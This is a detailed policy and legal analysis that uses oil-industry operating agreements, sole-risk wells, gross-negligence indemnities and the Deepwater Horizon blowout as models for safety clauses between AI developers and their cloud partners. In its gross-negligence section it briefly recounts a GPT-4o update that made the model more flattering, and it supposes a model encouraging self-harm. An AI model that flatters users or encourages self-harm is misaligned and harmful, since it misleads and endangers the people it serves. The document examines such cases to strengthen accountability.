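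However, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its public offering in November raised about $91.6 billion before fees, based on the terms announced in Anthropic (2026) and the extra shares it then sold through its banks. The private sale to suppliers raised another $26 billion. The total is about $250 billion, before any spending since September, compared with $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027.

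Amodei has also said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile, a level it expects to beat about nine times in ten, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. If it has done so, its plans already leave some room for lost sales.

Suppliers have their own reasons to keep Anthropic running. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX would be giving up its largest tenant, though it may be confident of finding another.

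The contracts seem to be a weak obstacle to pausing training for weeks or a few months, which Anthropic can afford and has begun to try. They are a much stronger obstacle to shutting down the service for a long time or going a year without new models. A developer with similar commitments and less cash would come under financial pressure sooner.

### What a safety suspension clause would need

A safety suspension clause would reduce the cost of a justified halt. The clause would have to define its trigger, because otherwise a developer could invent a safety problem to escape an expensive contract when demand fell. The trigger could be crossing a published danger threshold, a government order or a ruling by the independent panel that would decide on delayed releases. The clause would also have to specify whether it covers training, internal use, release or continued service.

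The parties would then have to divide the cost of the halt. One option is a lower standby rate, as in many rig contracts. If SpaceX halved its charge for six weeks, it would give up about $2.1 billion, and would presumably want a higher price at other times. Alternatively, the developer could pay in full and use the missed computing time after the halt, as a gas buyer can often collect gas later if it has paid for it but not taken it. That would be easier for suppliers that have borrowed against the rent, because they could still repay their lenders on schedule.

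The clause should also extend funding deadlines, adjust revenue targets for the length of the halt, and keep the halt from counting as a breach. Both sides should have to look for other uses for the machines, and any rent from a new customer should reduce the developer's bill. The relief would need a time limit and a rule for ending it early if the danger passes. As under the offshore lease rules, a developer that caused the danger through gross negligence or wilful misconduct would get no relief.

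None of the AI contracts disclosed so far appears to contain a suspension clause. The only known ways for Anthropic to leave its contracts are a supplier's breach, undelivered capacity or, with SpaceX, 90 days' notice. Musk's claimed right to reclaim computing power would let SpaceX stop supplying Anthropic but would not free Anthropic to stop using that computing power. The redacted terms could include a suspension clause, but Anthropic would have had good reason to tell investors about one, since it would make the commitments less risky.

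## Going ahead without the other partners

Most oil and gas joint operating agreements let partners who want to drill a well go ahead without the others, in what lawyers call a sole-risk, exclusive or non-consent operation. A partner that stays out pays nothing, but gives up its share of the output until the others have earned a large reward. Microsoft and OpenAI have also given each other more freedom to act alone since October 2025, but they have not announced what happens if one of them thinks the other's release is unsafe.

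### How a sole-risk well works

AAPL's *A.A.P.L. Form 610-1982* (1982) contains a typical American version of the procedure:

1. One partner sends the others written notice of the work, its location, depth, target formation and estimated cost.
2. The others have 30 days to decide whether to pay their share, or 48 hours if a drilling rig is already on site. Silence counts as a refusal.
3. The partners who want to go ahead decide who will carry the missing share. The partner that proposed the well can withdraw it if too few have joined.
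4. They must start work within 90 days of the end of the notice period or send a fresh notice. The operator normally does the work for them. If the operator has itself declined and no rig is on site, they can appoint one of themselves instead.
5. The participants bear the "entire cost and risk". If the well is dry, they must plug it and restore the site at their own expense.
6. If the well produces, the participants also take the declining partner's share of the output until its value reaches an agreed multiple of the costs that partner avoided. Its interest then returns automatically.

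In the earlier example, companies A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of a field. A proposes a $100 million well and C declines to take part. A and B cover C's $20 million in proportion to their own interests, so A pays $62.5 million in total and B pays $37.5 million. Their agreement sets the multiple at 300 percent, so they keep C's share of the output until they have recovered $60 million from it. That repays the $20 million C didn't contribute and adds $40 million for taking the risk in C's place. C gets its 20 percent back after three years if the well earns $100 million a year after taxes, royalties and running costs, but never gets it back if those earnings total less than $300 million over the well's life.

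The multiple determines how confident C has to be before it should join. Joining costs C $20 million whatever happens, but saves it from giving up $60 million if C's share of production reaches that amount. Ignoring the delay, C should therefore join if it thinks the chance of such a success is above one in three. At 500 percent, the threshold is one in five.

Kulander puts the usual American penalty at 200 to 500 percent of drilling and completion costs, and explains that it removes the free ride a co-owner gets under the default law. A Texas court upheld a 400 percent clause for that reason in *Hamilton v. Texas Oil & Gas Corp.* (1982). Some agreements don't allow a partner to stay out at all. *Alternative Agreements to the Form 610 Operating Agreement* says that under the American Petroleum Institute's form, the required vote commits every owner to pay its share, even for a new well.

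### Differences between the forms

*Sole Risk Provisions in Joint Operating Agreements for Unconventional Oil and Gas* (Desbarats, Todesco and Royer) compares the Canadian landmen's 2015 form with a 2014 international form for shale gas and similar resources. The table also includes the American form of 1982.

| | American | Canadian | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before going alone | Notice to the partners | Notice to the partners | The operating committee must first have rejected the work |
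| What the declining partner gives up | Its share of the well's output | Its share of the well's output | Its rights in the area around the well |
| Price of returning | A multiple of its share of the cost, left blank in the form | Typically 300% of drilling costs, or 500% for an exploratory well | Its share of the cost, plus an agreed premium |
| How it returns | Automatically | Automatically, unless it refuses | By paying when the others decide to appraise or develop the find |
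| Protection from losses | Participants bear the cost and risk | Indemnity, but not for lost profits or damage to the reservoir | Indemnity that includes those losses and environmental damage |

A figure of 300 percent means different sums in Canada and under the international form. In Canada it includes the cost itself, so the premium is 200 percent, while the international form adds the whole 300 percent to the cost. If the partners applied that international premium to C's $20 million share, C would have to pay $80 million in cash to return, instead of waiting for the well to produce. Premiums of 1,000 percent are not uncommon for international exploration wells, and would raise C's payment to $220 million. Desbarats and colleagues suggest that such terms help explain why sole-risk work is rare internationally but very common in Canada.

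The indemnities matter more for safety. Suppose A and B drill a sole-risk shale well, and fracturing the rock damages a nearby well that all three companies own. C could claim its lost production under the international form, but the Canadian form excludes that loss. Even the international form's indemnity may be worth little, because agreements rarely require the participants to set money aside to cover it. When they do, the wording is usually ambiguous and may be unenforceable.

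Both forms also restrict what partners may do alone. The international form forbids sole-risk work that conflicts with an operation the partners have approved. The Canadian form generally bars sole-risk work on a producing well, and it bars such work on any existing well if it could damage the well or would endanger health, safety or the environment. Desbarats and colleagues would also rule out work likely to interfere with future joint operations. Partners who know little about a resource could forbid all sole-risk work until they have finished an agreed set of initial tests.

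### What Microsoft and OpenAI can do alone

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI once depended heavily on when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. OpenAI alone could decide when it had built one, and it might then have been able to end or change Microsoft's rights. Fortune (2025) noted reports that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

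The companies have since rewritten their agreement twice. OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and an amendment on 27 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI | Allowed, alone or with others | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
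| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Through 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if that is sooner | Not mentioned |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's use of other clouds | Allowed for some products, but models sold to software developers stayed mainly on Azure | Allowed for all products, though they normally ship first on Azure |
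| Revenue-sharing payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | From OpenAI to Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |

Microsoft was free to pursue AGI, except that if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI before OpenAI had declared its own, the models could not exceed certain computing limits. Those limits were well above the computing used to train the leading models of the time.

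Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and strategy, concluded that the April amendment had ended the "until AGI" condition on revenue sharing. The panel might still matter for Microsoft's research rights, which the April announcement did not address. Although the panel's job was to judge a model's capability rather than its safety, the October agreement showed that the two companies could accept outside experts' judgement on a question worth billions of dollars to them. A similar panel for safety disputes is therefore plausible.

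Neither announcement mentions a right to veto a release on safety grounds. If Microsoft objected to a new model, OpenAI could probably release it anyway, through its own service or another cloud. OpenAI's promise to ship first on Azure makes this slightly less certain. The promise has an exception for cases in which Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. Read literally, the exception would not apply if Microsoft could run the model but refused because it thought the model dangerous. Microsoft might then argue that OpenAI had to wait. OpenAI would have a good answer, since a clause about which cloud comes first is unlikely to have been meant as a veto.

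Microsoft might also be able to use a model that OpenAI wanted to withhold. Under the October terms, Microsoft kept rights to the models' weights and the code that runs them. It also had temporary rights to OpenAI's research, which included models intended only for internal use. The announcement did not specify whether Microsoft could sell such a model to customers. Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI were to come "with appropriate safety guardrails", but OpenAI did not define these or name anyone to judge them. OpenAI's safety committee can halt OpenAI's own releases, but it isn't clear that Microsoft would have to follow its decision. Microsoft did not wait for the joint board in the India test.

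An objecting partner would also have money at stake. Bishop reports that in the quarter to September 2026, OpenAI brought Microsoft more revenue than either Xbox or search and advertising did. Turning down an important OpenAI model would be expensive for Microsoft, though less so now that it has its own frontier models, which Sweezy describes.

The announcements do not cover liability for a release that one partner opposed. Victims would probably sue the company that released the model, but they could also try to sue the partner that objected, because it trained the model or supplied the servers. How the two companies would split the cost depends on contract terms they haven't published. A written objection could help the objector recover its losses from its partner, but it could also hurt that company in front of a jury, because it would prove that the company foresaw the danger and still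 supplied what the release needed.

### A sole-risk rule for releasing models

AI partners could use the oil rule for these disputes. A partner that wanted to release a shared model would send the other its test results and a description of its safeguards. If the other objected, the first could still release the model on its own servers, but it would bear all liability for the release and indemnify the objector. The objector would earn nothing from the release unless it later joined.

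This rule is attractive because it makes a company risk its own money on its judgment that a release is safe. Suppose a developer expects to earn $2 billion from a release, and a catastrophe would cost $50 billion. If its partner would pay half the loss, the release is profitable on average when the chance of catastrophe is below 8 percent. If the developer must pay the whole loss, the limit falls to 4 percent. Executives who have called the risk negligible might become more careful after seeing the indemnity.

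A sole-risk rule would also prevent deadlock. If a timid or rival partner had a veto, the developer would have to persuade it or give up. Under a sole-risk rule, the developer could proceed without that partner's money, so a partner that only wanted to slow down a rival would gain little by objecting.

But under this rule, the other partners can only make a release more expensive, not stop it. Even if the rule works perfectly, the developer in the example would profit on average from a release with a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, because the expected loss of $1.5 billion is less than the $2 billion it would earn. Few people living near a refinery would accept those odds, and the potential victims of a release have no vote in the partnership. An indemnity between two companies also cannot undo deaths. The limit also assumes that the developer can pay. If it had only $10 billion, it could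 lose no more than that, and the release would look profitable up to a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

In Canada, where the law is unsettled, a co-owner without a contract might be able to get a court order to stop the others from producing oil. A sole-risk clause replaces that possible power with the right not to pay for the work. The 1982 form goes further and forbids certain work "without the consent of all parties", but Kulander reads the Texas case *Cone v. Fagadau* (2001) as suggesting that such words only excuse objectors from paying. The court worried that the owner of a small interest could otherwise destroy the land's value by refusing consent. Kulander notes that Curry has since proposed wording that would make the ban absolute. AI partners who wanted a real veto would need equally explicit wording.

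A sole-risk rule also gives the decision to whichever partner is most optimistic. Suppose two companies judge independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one. The chance that they release a dangerous model is 4 percent if both must approve and 36 percent if either can release it alone. Shared test results would narrow this gap but not eliminate it.

An indemnity can't fully protect the objecting partner either. Customers think of GPT models as OpenAI's even when Microsoft runs them, so a disaster on Microsoft's servers would damage OpenAI's reputation too. Some releases, including those of downloadable models, are also irreversible, whereas a sole-risk well stays where the partners drilled it. The October terms allowed OpenAI to publish downloadable models that met certain capability criteria.

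An oil lawyer could fairly object that sole risk never permitted dangerous work. The Canadian form would not let A and B carry out an unsafe operation on an existing well, even if they promised to pay for the damage. That bar does not cover new wells, but a shared model is more like an existing well because both partners already depend on it. If one partner's release caused a disaster, a government might force the model offline everywhere, as it did with Fable 5, and the objector would lose its own sales. Followed closely, the Canadian form therefore supports a ban on dangerous sole-risk releases more than a price for them.

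The partners would still have to agree on which releases were dangerous. They could use the thresholds in the developer's published safety framework and let the independent panel settle disputes. Either partner could release a model below those thresholds at its own risk, but would need the panel's clearance before releasing one above them. Publishing the weights would always require both partners' consent.

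Some details of the oil clause would have to change for AI. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Valence Operating Co. v. Dorsett* (2005) that an operator may start work before the notice period ends, if the agreement doesn't forbid it. With an AI model, that would allow a company to give 30 days' notice and launch the next day. Another Texas court held in *XTO Energy v. Smith Production* (2009) that a partner could not reverse its decision, even with time left in the notice period. That rule makes sense when someone has to book a rig, but a partner that approved a model should be able to change its mind if a new test reveals a danger.

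The objector would also need information sooner than in the oil industry. Under the Canadian form, a partner that declines a new well receives no data from it until 150 days after the rig has finished. A company that objected to a model on safety grounds should see reports of serious misuse immediately, so that it can protect its own customers and ask the panel for a halt. The indemnity should cover the objector's lost sales, as the international form's would, and the releasing partner should have to deposit money or buy insurance before the launch.

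The premium is harder to adapt. In oil, it penalizes a partner for letting others take the risk, but an AI partner that raises a safety concern is doing what the public would want. Charging that partner three times its share of the cost to rejoin would discourage honest objections. If rejoining were free, though, a partner might object to every release to get a free indemnity, then join the releases that went well. The revenue a partner loses while it stays out may be enough to deter this.

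The international form also lets a partner make a competing proposal, and the partners then vote on which has priority. A partner that objects to releasing an AI model could similarly propose releasing it only to vetted customers or with stronger filters. With two partners of equal weight, the vote would be tied. The oil form lets the operator break a tie, but the panel would be a better tiebreaker for a model near the danger threshold. The partners would then use sole risk mostly to settle disagreements about lesser harms that the releasing partner could afford to put right, such as bad tax advice from a model.

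## Indemnities and the exception for gross negligence

Partners who approve an oil well together normally share the loss if it goes wrong, even when the operator's carelessness caused it. The operator has to pay more only for conduct far worse than carelessness, such as gross negligence, and many agreements limit even that extra payment. AI companies' published contracts also limit what the companies must pay, but most of these contracts are with customers. How a developer and its cloud providers would divide the cost of a catastrophe isn't publicly known.

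### Why partners pay for the operator's mistakes

An oil operator is not supposed to profit from its role. King & Spalding's *2012 AIPN Model International Joint Operating Agreement* (2012) explains that a company that gains no extra benefit from running the work should not have to take on extra risk. The operator therefore pays the same percentage of an accident's cost as it does of any other cost. Zhang (2017), a lawyer at China National Offshore Oil Corporation, describes this as the industry's historical view.

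Under the AAPL form, co-owners divide "all costs and liabilities" from operations according to their interests, a phrase that covers much more than the monthly bills. *Liabilities of the Parties to a Model Form Joint Operating Agreement* compares this arrangement to a company that owns a whole field and would pay for its own blowouts as well as its own drilling.

Operators also want to work without their partners second-guessing every decision afterwards, according to UT Law CLE's *Apache v. Castex and the Willful Misconduct Standard* (2022). Non-operators have less reason to like the arrangement. They share the risks of the work but have no day-to-day control over it, as Pereira and Hall point out in *Joint Operating Agreement*.

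An operator that shares losses with its partners still has a reason to prevent accidents, because the partners also share the cost of precautions. Suppose a $100 million safety system would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by 1.2 percentage points, saving $120 million on average. An operator with a 60 percent interest would pay $60 million for the system and avoid $72 million of expected losses. The incentive is weaker for precautions that the operator can't charge to its partners, such as its executives' attention.

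### Where the protection stops

The exculpatory clause, which frees the operator from liability to its partners for ordinary mistakes, usually has exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Murphy writes in *Model Form International Operating Agreement*, a guide to the 1990 international form, that companies often accept these exceptions but then disagree about what gross negligence means. The form defines it to include "reckless disregard of or wanton indifference to" harmful consequences that the operator knew or should have known about, but exempts good-faith errors of judgment. Murphy thinks this definition favours operators and suggests deleting the exemption as a compromise.

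Some companies have left out the good-faith exemption. Law Insider's *Joint Operating Agreement Among BPZ Exploracion & Produccion S.R.L. and BPZ Norte*, a contract signed in 2012 for an offshore block in Peru, omits it but otherwise uses almost the same definition.

A company acts through its employees, so the contract also has to settle whose conduct counts. The 1990 form offers three choices:

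- all managers and supervisors in charge of field operations, and their superiors
- only the manager of a facility and that manager's superiors
- only the operator's most senior manager in the country

Under the narrowest choice, the operator could keep its protection even if a drilling supervisor recklessly ignored pressure readings, provided the senior manager had no part in it. But Energy Now's *Guidance on Joint Operating Agreements* warns that in a small company with few layers of management, more people may count as senior than the company expects.

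The 1990 form also lets the partners choose how much a grossly negligent operator must pay. The options are the whole loss; only the cost of repairing, replacing or removing damaged joint property; a fixed sum; or nothing beyond its normal share. Many operators insisted on the last option, arguing that no company would take the job without some control over its liability. Murphy thinks non-operators should never agree to that option.

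Even when an operator has agreed to bear the whole loss, the 1990 form excludes environmental, consequential and punitive damages from the operator's extra liability. Such terms can be broad. The Peruvian contract, for example, defines consequential loss to include lost profits and damage to the oil reservoir, and environmental loss to include cleanup, fines and spill damage to other people's property. These losses could make up most of the cost of a large offshore blowout.

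After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the drafters of the 2012 international form spent many hours debating operators' liability, but King & Spalding found that they changed little. The exception for gross negligence is still optional, covers only the conduct of senior supervisors, and excludes consequential and environmental loss. A 2023 edition kept the same fundamental principles, according to the law firm Bracewell (2023).

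### Dividing a $10 billion loss

Suppose company A operates a field and owns 60 percent of it, while B owns 25 percent and C owns 15 percent. An accident costs them $10 billion. The table shows how they would divide that cost among themselves, though victims may be able to claim more than these amounts from any one of them.

| What the contract provides | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
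| Ordinary negligence: all share | $6 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Gross negligence, no cap: A pays everything | $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gross negligence, $1 billion cap: A pays the first $1 billion alone | $6.4 billion | $2.25 billion | $1.35 billion |
| Gross negligence, no cap, but all share $8 billion of environmental loss | $6.8 billion | $2 billion | $1.2 billion |

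In the third row, A pays $1 billion alone and then 60 percent of the other $9 billion. With the cap, A's gross negligence adds only $400 million to its bill, because A would have paid 60 percent of that first billion anyway.

The last row shows that excluding environmental loss can matter almost as much as a cap. A pays $2 billion alone and 60 percent of the remaining $8 billion, for a total of $6.8 billion, $800 million more than it would have paid for ordinary negligence.

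An uncapped exception is harshest for an operator with a small stake. If A owned 10 percent of the field, a finding of gross negligence would raise its bill from $1 billion to $10 billion.

### Reeder v. Wood County Energy

A Texas case shows how much the clause can excuse. Wendell Reeder operated the Harris Sand Unit, one of two overlapping oil units in the Forest Hill Field. He said that four wells needed expensive tests or repairs, but his partners refused to pay. The agreement required the other owners' consent for any project he expected to cost more than $5,000, except in an emergency. He testified that he put in $154,000 of his own money before he ran out. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil production, separated the two units after some wells failed tests. Production from Reeder's unit stopped in September 2006, and the owners lost leases that Kulander describes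 as potentially worth millions of dollars.

Reeder had already sued some of the other owners in 2004, claiming that he alone had the right to possess the wells, and they counterclaimed. The trial judge told the jury that Reeder was liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but the jury still found against him. An appeals court upheld most of the result for a different reason. It decided that the exculpatory clause didn't apply to a breach of contract, so the owners didn't have to prove gross negligence.

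The Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision in August 2012. Wainwright (2012), in *Wendell Reeder v. Wood County Energy, LLC*, wrote for the court that the clause covered the owners' claims because the contract used the wording of the 1989 AAPL form. Earlier editions referred to "all such operations", which Texas appeals courts had mostly taken to mean work in the field. The 1989 edition refers to the operator's "activities under this agreement", which is broader. At the hearing, the lawyer Charles Watson told the court that the drafters changed the wording because courts kept misunderstanding the earlier versions.

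The court then found no evidence that Reeder had been grossly negligent. He had asked his partners for money, and when they refused, he spent his own. The owners recovered nothing on their claims under the operating agreement, even though Reeder had failed to keep the field producing. The judgment had also reversed awards that Reeder had never challenged, and a supplement to the Texas Supreme Court's *Reeder v. Wood County Energy, LLC* (2012) corrected that error.

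The AAPL's drafters thought the court had gone too far. Holden (2016) reports in *The A.A.P.L. Form 610-2015 Model Form Joint Operating Agreement* that they narrowed the clause in response. The table uses the texts quoted by UT Law CLE and by Sanders (2020) in *Working Interest Disputes Under AAPL 2015 Form 610 JOA*.

| AAPL edition | What the clause protects | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | The operator's conduct of operations | Gross negligence or a breach of the agreement |
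| 1977 and 1982 | "All such operations"; courts disagreed on whether this included other breaches of the agreement | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| 1989 | All "activities under this agreement" | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| 2015 | Only "authorized or approved operations" | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

Under the 2015 wording, the operator loses its special protection for accounting and other administrative work, according to Welborn Sullivan Meck & Tooley's *Changes to the Operator's Rights and Obligations*. It would presumably also lose that protection if it drilled a well its partners had never approved.

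Holden adds that the 2015 form protects an operator that departs from an approved plan because of new facts, as long as it acts reasonably. For example, an operator that changes course after meeting unexpected pressure in a well should not have to fear a claim from its partners for doing so.

### Does the operator have to know about the danger?

In Texas, gross negligence has two parts. Objectively, the conduct must be unjustifiable and likely to cause serious harm, judged from the operator's position at the time. Subjectively, the operator must have known about the danger and shown by its conduct that it did not care. Wainwright notes that merely thoughtless, careless or ineffective conduct does not qualify.

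This test is hard to meet. In *IP Petroleum v. Wevanco* (2003), the non-operators complained that the operator had failed to drill a well to the required depth. A trial court found gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but an appeals court found only ordinary negligence. According to Kulander, the court wanted proof of great wrongdoing, and a series of smaller errors was not enough. The operator had to know of an extreme risk of something like death, grievous injury or financial ruin.

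English law has no general definition of gross negligence in civil cases. If the contract defines the term, English courts will normally use that definition, according to Haynes Boone's *When Skin in the Game Meets Uninsurable Risk*. Otherwise they work out what the parties probably meant. In *The Hellespont Ardent* (1997), the judge thought the term could include serious indifference to an obvious risk, as well as conduct by someone who understood the risk.

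An operator that never looked at its pressure gauges would therefore have a better defence in Texas than in England. In Texas, it could argue that it did not know the well was dangerous, but an English court might answer that the danger was obvious. The international definitions are closer to the English approach on this point because they include consequences the operator should have known about.

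### What AI contracts cover

Most published AI contracts are standard terms for business customers, which companies revise often and replace with negotiated terms for some large buyers. In the versions available up to 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google Cloud generally limited their liability to about what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months and excluded most indirect losses, such as lost profits. A customer that paid $5 million a year and lost $200 million because of a model's mistake could normally recover no more than $5 million.

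OpenAI's business terms lifted the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Google Cloud's terms listed exceptions that included fraud but not gross negligence.

Even a contract without an exception for gross negligence may not fully protect a reckless company. OpenAI and Anthropic chose California law for their standard terms, and California does not let companies use a contract to escape liability for wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), which concerned a child who drowned at a summer camp, the state's Supreme Court also refused to enforce a release covering future gross negligence. The court described gross negligence as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary standards, which does not require actual knowledge of the danger. It is less certain how far the ruling applies to a cap negotiated by two large companies.

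The best-known AI indemnities cover copyright. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers, and pay any judgment, if a copyright holder sued them over the output of its Copilot assistants. Customers had to leave the built-in filters on. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within a few months. Anthropic's promise also covered customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, so the developer took on the copyright risk even though AWS ran the servers.

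These indemnities cover claims over intellectual property, so they would not help after a cyberattack or a biological attack. For other claims, the customer often indemnifies the AI company. OpenAI's business terms required customers to cover claims against OpenAI that arose from the customers' own applications or from use that broke OpenAI's rules. If a criminal used a small company's chatbot to plan an attack, OpenAI might be able to pass a victim's claim on to that company, which probably couldn't pay it.

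Much less is known about the contracts between developers and their cloud partners. None of Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft is publicly known to have promised to cover another's losses from a catastrophe, though the redactions in Anthropic's published contracts could hide such a promise. The terms Microsoft and OpenAI have announced don't settle whether either would cover the other's losses.

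If the contracts do leave this question open, the companies have no participating interests to set each one's share of the loss. Owning 14.6 percent of Anthropic's shares doesn't oblige Amazon to pay 14.6 percent of a claim against Anthropic. The companies would have to argue about who caused the harm, probably while the victims were suing them.

AI partners also have less reason than oil partners to excuse ordinary negligence. A developer sells its model for profit and usually pays for its own safety work. In the earlier example, a developer would pay the full $100 million for the safety system. If its partners had agreed to bear 40 percent of any loss, the system would reduce its expected losses by only $72 million, so the developer would save money by not buying the system.

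A cloud provider that only rents out machines has a better case for protection. It may earn a modest margin on a contract and have no say in how the developer trains the model, so it could reasonably refuse to accept billions of dollars in liability. AWS is in a different position with Bedrock because it runs the model, looks for misuse and takes part of the revenue. An AI agreement could therefore give a company more protection for supplying computing power than for operating a model.

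### What might count as gross negligence in AI

No known court ruling defines gross negligence in a case where a frontier model caused a catastrophe. Three kinds of conduct would probably lead to a dispute.

The first is releasing a model after it fails a safety test. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer's published framework requires strong safeguards for such a model, but the chief executive releases it without them to beat a competitor. This would probably meet even the Texas test, since the developer knew of an extreme danger and had no good reason to ignore it.

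Most failed tests would be less clear. The developer might add a filter, repeat the test and get a better result, or conclude that the test measured the wrong thing. The good-faith exemption in the 1990 international form could protect a developer that made an honest mistake. A court would probably ask whether anyone had checked the developer's reasoning before the release.

Overruling a safety team is weaker evidence by itself, because managers have to settle disagreements and the safety team can be wrong. OpenAI's release of an update that made GPT-4o more flattering is a mild example. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it released the update because other tests and users' reactions were positive. It called this the wrong decision. Vague unease about a model's tone doesn't amount to knowledge of an extreme risk. A written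 warning that the model was encouraging users to harm themselves would be much stronger evidence.

A partner's warning can also prove that a developer knew about a danger. Amazon's warning about the Fable 5 jailbreak would have mattered in court if someone had used the jailbreak in a devastating attack. Anthropic could have pointed to its review of the technique, which would have given it a much better defence than a developer that never read the warning.

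Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Under a clause like the AAPL's 2015 version, Microsoft would have lost its protection from claims for ordinary negligence because the partners had not authorized the work. If the test had caused serious harm, OpenAI could have claimed without proving that Microsoft was reckless. This is probably the most useful part of the 2015 wording for AI, because it is easier to establish whether a board approved a release than what an executive was thinking.

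The rule that only senior managers' conduct counts would also work differently in AI. On an oil rig, a supervisor several levels below the managers named in the contract may make the fatal mistake. Senior executives are more likely to decide whether to release a frontier model, so even a clause limited to their conduct could cover a reckless launch. It might not cover a reviewer who ignored signs of an attack on a service already running. The contract should name the roles that count, including whoever approves releases and whoever is in charge of detecting misuse.

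### Would the exception make developers more careful?

The argument for an exception is that companies shouldn't be able to make their partners pay for recklessness. King & Spalding argue that contractual protection should not encourage recklessness, and that a company negotiating an indemnity should not have to estimate how likely the other side is to act in bad faith. The exception can also correct the developer's incentives. If skipping the $100 million safety system would count as gross negligence, the developer would face the whole expected loss of $120 million and have a reason to buy the system. If the developer's extra exposure were capped at $1 billion, the system would save it only about $77 million, less than the system's price, and it would again have a reason not to buy.

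The strongest objection to the exception is that it can reward ignorance. Under the Texas test, the best evidence against a developer would be its own test results and its employees' written warnings. Lawyers might therefore advise staff to discuss dangers by telephone rather than in writing, or managers might avoid ordering a test that could produce damaging results. If only senior managers' conduct counts, employees have a further reason to keep bad news from those managers. Ramakrishnan's concern that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating risks applies here too, because a partner bringing a claim could use the same documents as a victim.

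But records can also protect a company. Reeder won because evidence showed that he had asked for money and spent his own, and a developer would similarly benefit from showing that it had investigated a warning. A company with no records might avoid a damaging email but would struggle to prove that it had acted in good faith. Laws such as SB 53 also require large developers to put at least some information about catastrophic risks in writing.

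The effect on records therefore depends heavily on how the contract defines gross negligence. A developer has more reason to avoid learning about dangers if the clause requires actual knowledge than if it also covers dangers the developer should have known about. AI partners could go further and list conduct that automatically removes the protection, without proof of what an executive believed. Examples include skipping a test that the safety framework requires, releasing a model without the promised safeguards or hiding a serious result from a partner.

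The contract could also give the developer a financial reason to disclose worrying test results. If the partners saw such a result and approved the release anyway, they would share any loss from the danger it revealed. The partners might respond by refusing to approve anything, so the contract would need a deadline for their decision and a way to take disagreements to the independent panel.

A precise list would also make the risk easier to insure. Haynes Boone warns that exceptions for gross negligence create uncertainty, encourage disputes after major incidents and can leave contractors with losses their insurance doesn't cover. BP and its partners had such a dispute after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. But a list can't anticipate every reckless act, and a developer might weaken its safety framework to have fewer promises to break. AI partners would probably still need a general exception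 for gross negligence alongside the list, with a cap high enough to matter.

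## The Deepwater Horizon test

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven men died, and oil poured into the sea for almost three months. BP operated the well, two other companies held stakes as non-operators, their operating agreement had an exception for gross negligence, and the contractors had indemnities, so the disaster tested most of the clauses that oil companies use to divide a loss. The non-operators eventually paid BP about $5.07 billion, but they settled before anyone had decided whether they owed it. Federal law also made one of them pay a penalty for a spill it had not caused.

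### The owners and what they knew

BP owned 65 percent of the well, the Texas company Anadarko Petroleum owned 25 percent, and MOEX Offshore, part of Japan's Mitsui group, owned 10 percent. As operator, BP designed the well and supervised the work. Transocean owned the rig and employed its crew. Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well, along with staff who monitored the well's data.

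Anadarko and MOEX had approved BP's spending on the well. Victims' lawyers alleged that the two companies could follow the work through drilling reports and live data, and should have stepped in. But Carl Barbier, the federal judge in New Orleans, held that Anadarko was not negligent because it was a non-operator, as Montgomery McCracken's *Deepwater Horizon* (2016) recounts. He later barred the government from arguing that Anadarko was at fault. As a result, no trial established how closely the partners had read the data or whether a careful partner would have raised the alarm.

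The ruling kept the usual link between control and liability, but it gave non-operators little reason to monitor the operator more closely. A partner that had studied the data and tried to direct the crew might have had a weaker defence than one that left everything to BP.

### A failed test and 36 minutes

By 20 April BP had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well sealed until another rig could bring it into production. The crew had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out. They were about to replace much of the heavy drilling mud, which also held the oil back, with lighter seawater. First they had to do a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well and checking that it stayed down. A rise would mean that something was leaking in.

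Barbier reconstructed the evening in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014):

- 4:55 p.m.: The test began. Pressure in the drill pipe later climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch, while a second pipe, the kill line, showed no pressure and no flow for half an hour.
- 7:55 p.m.: BP's well site leaders, its senior representatives on the rig, declared the test a success. Transocean's crew agreed.
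- 8:52 p.m.: One of the leaders, Don Vidrine, telephoned Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston. Hafle told him that a properly set-up test could not produce those two readings.
- 9:02 p.m.: The call ended, and neither man ordered a new test.
- 9:14 p.m.: After a pause for an unrelated check, Vidrine told the crew to carry on pumping seawater.
- About 9:38 p.m.: Oil and gas passed the blowout preventer, the set of valves on the seabed that could have shut the well.
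- 9:49 p.m.: The first explosion occurred.

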